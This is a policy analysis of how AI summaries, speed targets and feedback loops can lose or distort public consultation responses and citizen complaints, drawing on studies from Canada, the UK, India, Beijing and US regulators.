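The most detailed study of what summaries of thousands of texts leave out concerns a Canadian public consultation. In October 2025 the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public what a new national AI strategy should include. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions, from over 11,300 participants. The ministry used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify themes and classify the responses, and says human reviewers "validated and refined" the results. According to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, the ministry set a target of at least 90% success in categorizing responses but did not explain how it judged success.

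*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) checks two parts of the official summary, on education and on public trust, each six sentences long, against what people had written in English. After cleaning, there were 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust, from 2,861 people, 2,392 of whom answered both.

Mahajan's method relies on text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates for a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model in this study produced 3,072 numbers for each text. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and a measure called cosine similarity shows how closely two arrows point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones. The coverage score is then

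coverage of a response = its highest cosine similarity to any sentence in the summary.

A response scores well on coverage if it is close to just one of the six sentences. For example, a response with similarities of 0.21, 0.34, 0.62, 0.40, 0.18 and 0.29 has a coverage of 0.62, the highest of the six.

The official summaries' average coverage was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. Mahajan compared them with 2,000 random sets of six responses, treating each set as a summary. The random sets averaged 0.565 and 0.579, so the official summaries scored 9.1% and 8.0% lower. Mahajan also counted a response as excluded if its coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. By this measure, 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% on trust were excluded.

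### Who counted as excluded

Mahajan grouped responses with similar embeddings to see who these people were, and had GPT-4o-mini name each group from ten typical responses. The table lists ten of the sixteen groups. The figure for scepticism about trustworthiness is the total minus the published groups.

| Topic | Group | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
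| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community | 304 | 34.5% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Scepticism about AI's trustworthiness | 415 | at most 2.4% |
| Education | Scepticism about AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
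| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries mainly excluded dissenters. The top two rows of the table fit this conclusion, but the summaries covered two sceptical groups, with 719 responses between them, almost completely. Half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation counted as excluded, even though the summary on trust opens with the statement that trust "hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance". Something besides opposition to AI must have affected the scores, or the groups are poorly named.

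Embeddings also tend to reflect a text's subject more than its opinion. A response saying "AI will ruin our schools" can therefore score as a close match for "AI will transform our schools", even though it expresses the opposite view. This may have happened in Mahajan's analysis. The ministry wrote that people emphasized critical thinking "over narrow technical training", while the closest responses wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training focused on AI.

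### The cutoff and the baseline

The overall exclusion rates of 16.9% and 15.3% are almost useless for judging the quality of the summaries. People count as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average, and in any bell-shaped distribution about 16% of values are that low. If the ministry had written a worse summary that halved everyone's coverage, the average and the standard deviation would have halved too, and the same people would have counted as excluded.

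Differences between groups are more informative. The groups ranked in the same order when Mahajan moved the cutoff, and the same groups were at a disadvantage under two other embedding models. Results for individuals were less consistent. The models gave the same result for 86% to 91% of people, but that includes the majority, whom no model excluded. If each model excluded about 16% of people, only about 55% to 70% of those excluded by one were also excluded by another.

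The random baseline has a different weakness. Embeddings capture style as well as subject, and the six randomly chosen responses are written in a similar style to the other public responses. A ministry's formal prose would probably score lower than those six even if it made the same points. Rewriting the random responses in official language before scoring them would be a fairer test.

The gap is also less unusual than Mahajan's statistics suggest. He reports a probability below one in a thousand that a random set would score as low as the official summary. But both official scores are only about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average, so if the random scores followed a bell curve, about one set in sixty would score that low.

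A further comparison found that about 80% of the key phrases in the official summaries also appeared in people's responses, but the summaries contained only 13% of the public's key phrases on education and 18% on trust. Mahajan calls this pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but any honest six-sentence summary of thousands of texts would use mostly the public's ideas and omit most of them. Each summary yielded 30 phrases, while each set of responses yielded more than 2,200.

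Mahajan acknowledges that low coverage can result from fair generalization. For example, someone who wrote that AI will destroy the teaching profession may get a middling score against "concerns about job displacement", even though the summary arguably includes the point. The official report also contains relevant passages outside the twelve sentences in the study. One describes people as "divided between optimism for AI’s potential and skepticism about its risks". BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, which counted keywords, also found that the public was divided.

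The study also can't show that language models caused the gaps. People reviewed the models' work before publication, and Mahajan had no summary written by people alone to compare with the official one. Officials summarizing 2,757 responses in six sentences on their own might have omitted the same groups. The study does give good reason to read the roughly 170 excluded responses in the group that distrusted technology and oversight, and to decide whether the summary should have mentioned something in them.

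### Short, unusual and assertive responses

Mahajan also estimated how people's writing affected their coverage. The shortest fifth of responses scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust, both about a third of a standard deviation. Responses far from the centre of their group scored 0.010 and 0.006 lower, respectively. Assertive responses, with words such as "must" and "essential", scored 0.023 and 0.025 higher.

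These estimates are less reliable than their narrow error margins suggest. Mahajan tried to compare responses that were alike in other ways, but the features he held constant include the ones he was testing. A short response can't have the same word count as a long one, so the method had no true matches. In a simpler regression, unusualness was the strongest predictor. That result is partly built in, because a summary of what most people said will be far from the response of anyone who said something else.

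Of the people who answered on both topics, 154 counted as excluded on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. These people may have written in a way that summaries capture poorly, or held the same unpopular view on both topics.

If summaries do give less weight to short submissions, this matters more for complaints than for consultations. A person with a strong opinion about AI policy can write three paragraphs, but a frightened parent may send only "boiler smells funny, kids have headaches."

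### Comments with a profile attached

Canada's respondents differed in both what they said and how they said it, whereas *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* kept the wording constant. The study had models summarize each of 10,000 comments that people had sent to US federal agencies, first with no information about the writer and then with a profile giving an age, gender, education, political affiliation and location. The models came from products that the federal government has approved for security, but the approval does not cover fairness.

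The study's initial results show that the profiles changed the summaries. Phrases such as "She urges" appeared only for women, some criticisms became weaker, and the framing varied with the writer's politics. On the study's index, where 1 means that demographic information makes no difference, the models averaged below 0.5. Under the study's interpretation, this means citizens get less than half of equal representation.

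That interpretation goes too far. A score of 0.4 on an index of wording and emphasis does not mean that the summaries left out 60% of anyone's argument. The word "she" is also natural when the prompt says the writer is a woman. Models can produce different summaries of the same text, so the test needs to measure how much the wording changes when the profile stays the same.

Agencies can avoid much of the problem by not giving the model a profile. A complaint form may well ask for age or ethnicity so that the agency can monitor fairness, but the summarizing model doesn't need the answers. Withholding the profile would not help in cases like Rickman's, where the person's gender was in the text itself.

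### Counting themes with Consult

Another approach is to have a model label every response by theme and count the labels. Consult, a tool from the British government's Incubator for AI, suggests a list of themes for each consultation question. Policy officials edit the list, and Consult then assigns the themes to all the responses. Officials can see how common each theme is and read the original responses, so omissions are easier to correct than in a prose summary.

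The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, Consult's labels scored 0.816 against a reviewer's, compared with 0.710 for two reviewers' labels against each other. Consult performed equally well for disabled and non-disabled people. In an earlier trial of Consult on responses about cosmetic procedures, Makinson and colleagues' *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2025) found an F1 score of 0.76 and an almost identical ranking of themes.

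The comparison between reviewers makes Consult look better than it should, because the reviewers started from its labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. A single reviewer left the labels on 73% of responses unchanged. If two reviewers each independently changed a random 27%, they would give identical labels to only about 53% of responses (0.73 × 0.73). Each would agree with Consult more often than with the other reviewer, regardless of whose labels were right.

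The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests how much the starting point matters. The department built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and tested it in two ways. The tool's labels scored 0.93 against reviewers' edited versions of them and 0.75 against labels people assigned without seeing the tool's. It found 90% of the final themes in live use, but only 124 of the 165 themes (75%) that people had identified independently. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

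Both tools are probably good enough to show a minister the main themes of a consultation. There is much less evidence about how well they handle rare themes. When the Incubator for AI checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, it left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. Most questions had between 3,000 and 5,000 responses, so a theme that 150 people had raised could be missing from the test.

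Reviewers also marked 4.5% of the 70,738 responses in that part of the evaluation, or about 3,200, as "None of the above", meaning the response raised a substantive point that no theme covered. The Incubator for AI took this as reassurance that the list contained all the common themes, which is reasonable for a consultation. In a complaints office, though, these responses are the ones most likely to describe a new fault. Consult could not choose "None of the above" itself, so without the reviewers these responses would have received an unsuitable theme or none at all.

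Consult's other mistakes were also mostly omissions: reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498. Both Consult and the reviewers struggled with answers that came through a campaign website. In the first round, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. The size of the increase suggests that these scores depend heavily on how the reviewers work.

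### What human analysts miss

Human analysts also leave things out. They usually draw up a list of themes after reading a sample, and the Department for Transport's guidance recommends 100 to 200 responses. Analysts who read 200 of 5,000 responses have a 13% chance of missing a theme that 1% of people raised, and an 82% chance of missing one that only five people raised. They may still notice a missed theme while labelling the remaining responses, but in large consultations they sometimes label only a sample, whereas the department's tool reads every response.

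Analysts also get tired, and few would read the last hundred of 5,000 responses as carefully as the first hundred. In the Consult evaluation, the median time for checking a response was 19 seconds, so checking 5,000 responses to one question would take about 26 hours. DSIT's *Consult*, the government's official record of the tool, describes many parts of the manual process as prone to human error.

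Some themes that a model finds and people don't may be real. In the Department for Transport's independent test, half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the human list. The evaluation did not establish how many of these were invented, how many were trivial and how many were points the analysts had overlooked.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that in several studies, people preferred models' summaries to human ones and found fewer invented facts in them. It also questions some of the methods behind such results, including the use of models as judges, because models can favour their own writing. Preference tests have a further problem when applied to complaints, because a reader who has not seen the original letters can judge whether a summary is clear but cannot tell what it leaves out.

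None of these studies fairly compared a model with a team of analysts. A fair comparison would give both the same thousand complaints and the same length limit, then check each summary for problems known to be in the complaints.

### From opinions to incidents

A short summary of a consultation can reasonably omit a view held by five people out of 5,000, unless their argument is unusually good. Complaints report events rather than opinions, so even a rare one can be urgent. If five people out of 5,000 report smelling gas in the same street, they need an answer that day.

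A deadly fault can account for a very small share of complaints. The 926 complaints about the cars recalled for the faulty ignition switch made up only around 1% of the complaints the American road safety regulator received in the year or so before the recall, and not all of them concerned the switch. A report that listed only themes above 5% of complaints would have omitted it.

Average coverage is almost useless for finding an omission of this kind. Suppose a summary of 1,000 complaints leaves out three about a gas leak, so their coverage is 0.1 instead of 0.7. The average falls by less than 0.002. Individual scores are more useful because the three complaints would be near the bottom of a list sorted by score, where someone could look for them.

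A summary can get a high coverage score and still leave out a serious danger. Suppose three tenants write that their boiler gives them headaches, a possible sign of carbon monoxide, and 200 write that theirs is cold. The sentence "Many tenants reported faulty boilers" is close to all 203 complaints, so they would all count as covered, even though the summary doesn't mention the headaches. Embeddings measure how similar two texts are overall, so a single word that signals danger can have little effect on the score.

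A model can search separately for rare and serious points. The Department for Transport's tool looks for "golden insights", themes that only a few people mention but that may matter for policy. Across three live consultations, reviewers ended up with 749 of these, about 90% of which the tool had found. But the reviewers could see the tool's list, and the independent test covered only main themes, so nobody knows how many rare themes the tool and the reviewers both missed. A complaints office would also need to define what matters by possible harm instead of relevance to policy.

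Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI tools for summarizing scientific literature should report how much they removed and how easily a reader could recover it. A summary of complaints could state that it reflects 940 of 1,000 letters and link to the other 60. At the Consult reviewers' pace, an official could read those 60 in about twenty minutes, but might still miss the three letters about headaches, because they could be among the 940.

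## Speed targets and feedback loops

A minister who can't read ten thousand letters usually gets a summary with some numbers, such as how many complaints officials closed and how quickly. These numbers are easy to collect because every closed case has an opening and a closing date. They can also affect officials' careers, so they influence how officials handle complaints and, in time, whether people bother to complain.

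### India's national grievance system

India's grievance portal, CPGRAMS, received 1,520,576 grievances between 1 January and 15 July 2026. Central ministries disposed of theirs in 13 days on average, ANI reports, against a limit of 21 days. The average in 2014 was 157 days, according to IANS's *Govt’s CPGRAMS becomes one of world's largest digital public grievance redressal platforms* (2026). Most of the improvement had happened by November 2024, as the average for January to November of that year was already 13 days, according to the government's press office, PIB.

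Disposing of a grievance means closing it, with or without a remedy. Suppose a roads office needs 24 days to arrange a repair. If it closes half its complaints on the second day by telling people that another agency owns the road, its average closing time falls to 13 days, even though it repairs no road sooner.

Indian officials were closing complaints without resolving them before language models came into use. The Pioneer's *Resolve public grievances Properly* reports that ministries disposed of nearly 90% of grievances between 2016 and 2019. A parliamentary committee found that "there was no redressal" in several cases where officials had told people to approach their state government and closed the complaint without forwarding it.

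In March 2025 a member of parliament asked the government about such closures and about independent audits. The written answer, Lok Sabha's *Efficacy of Grievance Redressal by CPGRAMS* (2025), gave the number of grievances redressed, the time limit, the number of citizen surveys and departments' progress in a government index. It did not describe any audit of individual closures.

In June 2026, the minister responsible, Jitendra Singh, acknowledged that people often remained dissatisfied after officials had formally disposed of their grievances, according to ANI's *AI-HI Hybrid Model for Grievance Redressal* (2026). The government has responded with a model that combines AI with "human intelligence", meaning follow-up by people, but Singh described only in general terms how the work would be divided.

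The best evidence on satisfaction comes from a call centre that rings people after their cases close. It collected 266,560 responses about central ministries in the first half of 2026, according to PIB's June report on CPGRAMS. Of the respondents, 57% said their grievance had been resolved and 44% were satisfied with the result. Results for state governments were worse. Tech Observer reports that of 30,621 respondents in April, 44% said their grievance had been resolved and 28% were satisfied.

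Appeals are the closest published equivalent to reopened cases. Central ministries closed 1,089,187 grievances in those six months and received 191,546 appeals, or about 18 for every 100 closures. If the people who answered the phone were typical, about 467,000 of the closures left a problem unresolved. In that case, at most about four in ten of the people affected appealed, so a ministry that used appeals to count its failures would miss most of them.

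### Fast departments and unresolved grievances

The June report also makes it possible to compare speed with results. The table lists the ten departments with the most responses reporting an unresolved grievance, from fastest to slowest.

| Department | Average days to close | Said the grievance was unresolved | Appeals per 100 closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Affairs | 2 | 60% | 33 |
| Posts | 3 | 36% | 26 |
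| Telecommunications | 7 | 44% | 34 |
| Banking | 8 | 41% | 21 |
| Identity numbers (Aadhaar) | 11 | 38% | 25 |
| Home Affairs | 14 | 53% | 17 |
| Railways | 21 | 47% | 26 |
| Labour | 25 | 43% | 23 |
| Petroleum and Natural Gas | 32 | 21% | 14 |
| Income Tax | 34 | 28% | 15 |

The fastest department had the worst feedback, and the two slowest had the best. The delay itself is unlikely to have improved the feedback. A tax office can correct its own mistake, while Consumer Affairs probably depends more on companies it doesn't control. Still, average disposal time alone would be a poor guide to which departments solve people's problems.

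The government ranks departments every month on an index that partly accounts for this. Efficiency, mainly closing cases on time, makes up 45% of the score. Feedback makes up 30%, split equally between how few people appeal and how many answer the survey favourably.

A further 6% depends on how few grievances a department files under "Others". This discourages careless filing, but it also gives officials a reason to force an unfamiliar problem into a familiar category. In June, the railway ministry had 1,917 of its 7,461 grievances under "Others". Moving them all to existing headings, even wrong ones, would have raised the ministry from 36th to 34th among the 42 larger departments, but analysts would have lost the group of grievances most likely to contain a new fault.

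Scores can also change because the government measures something differently. PIB (2026) explains that the index used only online feedback in July 2026 because the portal was moving to a new call centre. In June, 57% of people who gave feedback on the Labour Ministry by phone reported a resolution, compared with 18% of those who gave it online in July. The drop is probably because people with unresolved problems are more willing to fill in a form unprompted, since the ministry is unlikely to have become so much worse in a month.

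Appeals fell from 32,269 to 19,778 in the same month, although the portal received 13% more grievances. The Department of Posts closed about 7,600 grievances in both months, but appeals against it dropped from 1,990 to 1,164. Perhaps fewer people appealed because nobody called to ask whether they were satisfied, in which case the department gained points without improving its replies.

New categories can also make a problem appear to shrink. Complaints filed as "Employer's grievance" fell from 7,892 in 2024 to 3,854 in 2025, partly because complaints were moved to other categories, according to PIB's June report.

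The government does use the portal to detect wider problems. Singh said that the same complaint from different parts of the country indicates "a systemic flaw", and since April the monthly reports have examined complaint categories that recur year after year. Between February 2025 and June 2026, the most senior officials held 377 review meetings, where they resolved 1,812 cases and took up 63 wider policy issues. The policy issues may matter more than the individual cases, but the index gives no points for them.

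### Beijing's rankings

Beijing evaluates its offices on how many 12345 hotline complaints they respond to, how many they resolve and how many callers are satisfied. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) studies the system through 42 interviews, official documents and more than 60 hours of observation.

In 2017 a resident kept calling the hotline for two weeks about a blocked storm drain. The district's urban management bureau and the local township each said it was the other's job, and nobody came until her complaint spread on social media. One official recalled that the best way to handle an unclear case had been "to prove it wasn't your job".

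From 2019 the city circulated monthly rankings within the government, with "honor lists" for the best offices and "shame rolls" for the worst. Software began sending complicated complaints to all the agencies involved and naming one agency as coordinator. If an agency delayed the work, every agency on the case lost points. A street office could therefore show a bureau's inaction on a screen in front of the district's leaders.

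Average resolution times fell from over 20 days to under five by the end of 2022. The share of multi-agency complaints that offices resolved jointly rose from 42% in 2017 to 78% in 2022. By the city's own figures, the resolution rate was 96.7% and the satisfaction rate was about 97% in 2024 (Beijing Municipal Government, *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released*, 2025).

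Offices very probably became more responsive, since the interviews and the figures agree. But the study compares one city before and after a reform that combined rankings, software and strong pressure from the Communist Party, so it can't show how much each contributed. Li and colleagues also had insider access to the reform and relied on official statistics.

They warn of "performative compliance", in which officials close a case within the seven-day limit with a quick fix that doesn't address the cause. They cite earlier research for this and don't measure how common it is in Beijing. Officials can also raise their resolution rate by getting cases excluded from it, as some Chinese townships try to do. An office that resolves 900 of 1,000 complaints has a rate of 90%, but if it gets 60 of the unresolved ones excluded, the rate rises to 96% (900 of 940).

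In autumn 2022, complaints about pandemic lockdowns and access to medical care flooded the hotline, and street offices had no power to resolve many of them. Yet the city's resolution rate reached 97% by the end of that year. Such complaints may have been a small share of the annual total, or officials may have excluded them from the rate or counted an explanation as a resolution.

The rankings also encouraged prevention. In June, one district began inspecting air-conditioner drains and other common sources of summer complaints to reduce hotline calls in July. But few calls may also mean that residents have given up on complaining.

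### People who stop reporting

Suppose a streetlight fails and 100 residents report it. The council replies to each that it has "passed this on", closes the reports and does nothing. If 70% of the people who get this reply each month report the light again the next month, monthly reports fall from 100 to 70, 49, 34, 24 and then 17. The council would see the same decline if it had 100 broken lights, each reported monthly by one resident until it was mended, and mended 30% of the remaining lights every month. Because of the decline, the council might move its repair crew elsewhere, which would make a repair even less likely.

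The best evidence for this loop comes from a system without AI. In 2017 Fredrik Sjoberg, Jonathan Mellon and Tiago Peixoto analysed records from FixMyStreet, a British website for reporting faults such as potholes. People whose first report was successful were 57% more likely to send a second. This is an association, and some of the difference may reflect where people lived. Li and colleagues describe something similar in Beijing before the reform, when residents learned that only public embarrassment would get officials to act.

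Some people keep complaining, and PIB's June report describes repeated grievances about the same stretches of road after officials had assured people that another agency would act. Those places stay visible in the records, but the count leaves out everyone who reported once and gave up. Language models could strengthen the feedback loop because they can write a polite, detailed reply to a complaint that nobody has acted on. This is a prediction, since the evidence above concerns human replies.

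The same mechanism can also increase complaints. Singh attributes the growth in complaints to a government that is "responsive" and "prompt", and the official factsheet that IANS summarizes presents the rise from 301,000 grievances in 2014 to about 2.7 million in 2024 as a sign of growing trust. The FixMyStreet result makes this plausible. But India also made complaining much easier, with a mobile app and more than 500,000 centres where people can get help, so the total can't show how much of the rise came from trust. In Beijing, requests rose by 12.9% in 2024 although the official resolution rate was already very high.

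A rise in complaints after a service improves can therefore be a good sign. But it can slightly lower the score on India's index, because 3% of that score depends on receiving few grievances per officer.

An agency could break the loop by keeping each case open until the complainant or an inspector confirms the repair. It could also track whether each person files another complaint, instead of tracking total complaints. If people file again more often after a repair than after an empty reply, a drop in complaints from a district with many empty replies is a reason to send someone to inspect it.

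### Models trained on past closures

A model can also learn from the empty replies. For PIB's June report, researchers read about 50 randomly chosen closed cases in each of ten common categories. Officials had often closed road complaints by naming another agency. They had closed complaints about missing pension contributions with remarks such as "necessary action is awaited from the employer", and many about identity records with a standard line such as "advised suitably".

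Suppose officers closed 60 of every 100 road complaints of a certain kind by naming another agency, and dealt with the other 40 themselves. Their agency then trains a model on these records to recommend what to do next. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it will recommend the more common response every time. Officers with a deadline accept 90 of every 100 recommendations and decide the other ten as before, so six of those ten are also referrals. The next set of records shows 96 referrals instead of 60, and a model trained on those will have even fewer examples of repairs to learn from.

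The loop amplifies whatever officers did most often, which may be the right thing. If they had referred only 40 complaints in 100, the same process would have cut referrals to four in 100. Fewer referrals would help residents if the office was responsible for the roads, but would waste the office's time if it wasn't.

The evidence for the first step comes from human officers. The rest is an inference from how training works. Researchers have not observed it in CPGRAMS, where the Samadhan Didi chatbot does not decide whether to close a case. The inference is reasonable because a wrongly closed complaint, like a wrongly discarded tip, goes uncorrected unless someone appeals or checks.

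India already collects many of the corrections it would need. In six months, 114,327 people told the call centre that a closed grievance was unresolved. A model trained on their answers instead of the closures could flag for officers any proposed reply that resembles ones that left grievances unresolved. Some of these people will have asked for something the rules don't allow, such as a second change to a date of birth, so staff would have to check a sample of the answers.

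Senior officials can carry out such checks. Webindia123's *Finance Ministry strengthens pension grievance redressal through senior-level monitoring* (2026) reports that the top official in the Department of Financial Services has personally reviewed 20 randomly chosen closed grievances every month since January 2024. If 10% of closures were improper, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one improper closure. The agency would also need to decide some cases without the model's advice, so that its records still show what officers would do on their own.

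### Inspections that follow complaints

The third loop begins with the sensible rule of sending inspectors where people complain. Suppose two districts each have 100 faults, and residents report 30 in the first and 10 in the second. The city has 40 more inspections to allocate, and each finds one unreported fault.

If the city allocates inspections in proportion to complaints, it sends 30 to the first district and ten to the second. Its records then show 60 faults in the first and 20 in the second, so the inspections seem to confirm that the first district is three times worse, although the two are identical. If the city sends all 40 inspections to the district with more complaints, the records show 70 faults there and ten in the other, and a model that uses these records to plan next year's inspections will favour the first district even more.

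The strongest evidence on feedback loops comes from policing, and from statistical software older than today's language models. In 2018 the computer scientist Danielle Ensign and her colleagues showed mathematically and in simulations how software that learns from crimes police discover can keep sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Adding residents' reports to the data weakened the loop but did not remove it. The researchers removed it by giving less weight to incidents found in places where the software was already likely to send a patrol.

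One advantage of complaints over crime records is that when an inspection leads to a repair, residents have less to complain about the next year, and the city can turn its attention elsewhere. The feedback loop is stronger where inspectors record violations but seldom get them fixed.

A city can weaken the loop by recording why it made each inspection and keeping the faults inspectors found separate from those residents reported. It can then divide the faults inspectors found by the number of inspections. In the example, both districts have one fault per inspection, so the threefold gap came from residents' willingness to complain and the city's choice of where to inspect.

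## Finding hidden problems and checking for lost complaints

Inspection records and complaint counts rely on categories set in advance. A problem that has no category yet appears only in the text of complaints, and few offices have had the staff to study all of it. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* describes this difficulty in hospitals. An established coding method can reveal "hot spots", where patients often come to harm, and "blind spots", which staff overlook. But coding complaints by hand takes so long that hospitals often settle them one at a time without addressing their common causes.

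### What a model can find in the text

A language model can read every complaint and group those that describe the same event, whatever heading staff filed them under. Suppose three parents complain that speech therapy stopped in April, and a council files the complaints under "communication", "staff conduct" and "special education". A model that extracts what happened and when would group them.

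A model can also group reports that describe the same problem in different words. A 2015 audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that some car manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in their reports to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, and wrote phrases such as "strange odor" instead. A keyword search for "fire" would miss these reports, but a model that compares meanings could group them with reports of smoke and melted wiring. It could also group complaints written in different languages, as long as the agency checks how well it handles each language.

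This kind of reading is cheap. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that Brazil's federal ombudsman spends about $20 a month on a project that uses Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to group comments from satisfaction surveys. The comments showed that people found some replies slow or too standardized, problems that the office's workload figures had not captured. The team mainly uses the project to explain past events, but says it would build in automatic alerts if it were starting again.

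Financial regulators are adopting similar tools quickly. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that 197 financial authorities in 140 countries use some form of "suptech", or technology for supervising firms, compared with 54 that reported using any in 2022. Analysing complaints is only one use of suptech. The World Bank's *Innovative data-driven approaches for more proactive market conduct supervision* expects AI to help supervisors act before harm to consumers becomes widespread. Davidson (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans to use AI to detect harm faster. Because these are plans and expectations, evidence that such tools can find hidden problems has to come from tests on past data.

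### Tests on past problems

Nobles, Lall and colleagues (2022) ran a careful test of this kind in *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats*. They searched the short notes that nurses make when patients arrive at emergency departments in New York hospitals. They used a topic model, an older method that finds words that tend to occur together. It first learned 25 common topics, such as vomiting and nausea, from past notes. It then learned 25 new topics, as different as possible from the first set, from the latest notes. The system looked for unusual numbers of patients who arrived within a few hours and whose notes matched one of the new topics, sometimes at a single hospital or in one age group. One cluster it found was nine patients who had drunk tainted coffee.

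The test covered 28 million visits between 2010 and 2016. City health officials rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from this system and 500 from a keyword method, without knowing which was which. They judged 320 of the system's clusters to be meaningful, compared with 246 from the keyword method. But they considered only 26 of the system's top 200 clusters highly relevant to public health, or about one in eight. Another 102 described real events that did not interest them, including 28 clusters of traffic accidents.

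The researchers also ran the system on data from the first wave of COVID-19. Of the 33 highest-scoring clusters, 29 were probably COVID cases from between 18 March and 5 April 2020. But New York had confirmed its first case on 1 March, so these clusters would have helped the city follow the disease from hospital to hospital, not discover it. Most patients had a cough or a fever, which were already common topics in the system, so only a large number of such patients would stand out.

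Lead times were much longer in the study of vehicle complaints by Jones and colleagues. Individual warnings about the cars in General Motors' ignition switch recalls came between 25 days and 16.3 years before the recall. Some were based on very few complaints. The 2006 warning about the Cobalt came from 29 complaints over a year, and one about the Pontiac G5 came from eight over 14 months. A method this sensitive can detect rare faults but will also produce many false alarms.

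Jones and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate because they cannot tell whether most of their warnings were correct. Many surges in complaints never lead to a recall, and many recalls happen without a surge. They suggest asking experts to assess a random sample of the warnings that led to nothing. If the experts judged 30 out of 100 worth pursuing, the true share of all such warnings would probably lie between 22% and 40%. Other studies report predicting recalls accurately, but Jones and colleagues distrust these results because, as in the tipline test, the models were often trained on cases later than the ones they predicted.

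In *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) trained a model on older complaints about American bank accounts and tested it on newer ones. Of the 176,942 complaints they used, 15% ended with the bank paying money. Given one complaint that won money and one that didn't, the model ranked the successful one higher 78% of the time, compared with 69% for a simpler method based on word frequencies.

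Wang and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the model to flag firms early, but they did not test it against known failures. The model also predicts what a bank will do, not whether the bank harmed anyone, so it would rate a bank that refused every valid claim as harmless. Of the characteristics they compared, the bank's identity was most strongly associated with the outcome. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases and Capital One in under 15%.

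### From a warning to earlier action

None of these studies shows that an agency acted sooner because of a model. After Hurricane Sandy closed clinics in October 2012, New York's epidemiologists found through manual review that more emergency patients needed dialysis, methadone or oxygen, and created a new category for them. Nobles and colleagues' system later found a similar pattern in the same data. It might have saved the epidemiologists some work, but nobody measured how much time it would have saved.

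Officials also have to find a warning convincing enough to investigate. NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the recalled General Motors cars between 2003 and the recall, and in 2007 its managers turned down a proposal to investigate. The average lead time of 7.43 years in the vehicle study is therefore the most that NHTSA could have gained, and only if it had investigated every warning immediately. More complaints might not have helped. Jones and colleagues cite a simulation in which a large volume of complaints lengthened the time between the discovery of a defect and the recall.

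An agency could measure the benefit of a model's warnings by showing staff a random half immediately, holding back the other half for three months, and comparing how soon staff opened an investigation into each problem. At the vehicle study's rate of ten warnings a week, each group would have about 260 in a year. The agency would have to exempt any warning that involved deaths or serious injuries, so the trial would provide little evidence about the most important cases.

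### Reading a sample of the discards

No model can find a pattern in complaints that an earlier filter removed. The simplest check on a filter is for a person to read a random sample of what it discards. If a share *p* of the discards is relevant, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no relevant complaint is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An office that finds nothing relevant in a sample of 300 discards can therefore be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its discards are relevant. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

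Even a small share of the discards can be a large number of complaints. NHTSA set aside about 70,000 complaints in 2014. Even if a sample of 300 of them had contained no relevant complaints, 700 of the rest could have been relevant. To estimate recall, an agency has to multiply the share of discards that are relevant by the number of discards, then compare the result with the number of relevant complaints that the filter kept.

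NHTSA would have needed a much smaller sample to discover that something was wrong. In 2019, staff judged that 43% of complaints needed further review. By that standard, more than a third of the complaints set aside in 2014 would have needed further review, so a sample of 20 set-aside complaints would have included about seven that did.

In the test of the Environmental Protection Agency's tipline by Majumder and colleagues, about 101 of the 1,425 tips that the filter would discard each year were relevant. A sample of 200 discarded tips should therefore contain about 14 relevant ones, though the number could easily range from 8 to 21 by chance. If staff found 14, they could estimate that the filter was losing between 60 and 160 relevant tips a year. At ten minutes a tip, reading the sample would take about 33 hours a year.

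The sample is much less reliable for rare tips, as the table shows.

| Tips of this kind among the 1,425 discards | Expected number in a sample of 200 | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 101 (all relevant tips) | 14.2 | Almost zero |
| 18 (those that seemed to need action) | 2.5 | 6% |
| 10 (criminal matters) | 1.4 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 64% |
| 1 (a single whistleblower's report, for example) | 0.1 | 86% |

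The agency could find more of the lost tips by sampling from the discards that the filter scored between 0.14 and 0.86. By the earlier figures, these 404 discards include 93 of the 101 relevant tips, and the other 1,021, which scored lower, include eight. A sample of 200 from the 404 would include about 46 relevant tips, compared with about 14 in a sample of the same size from all the discards.

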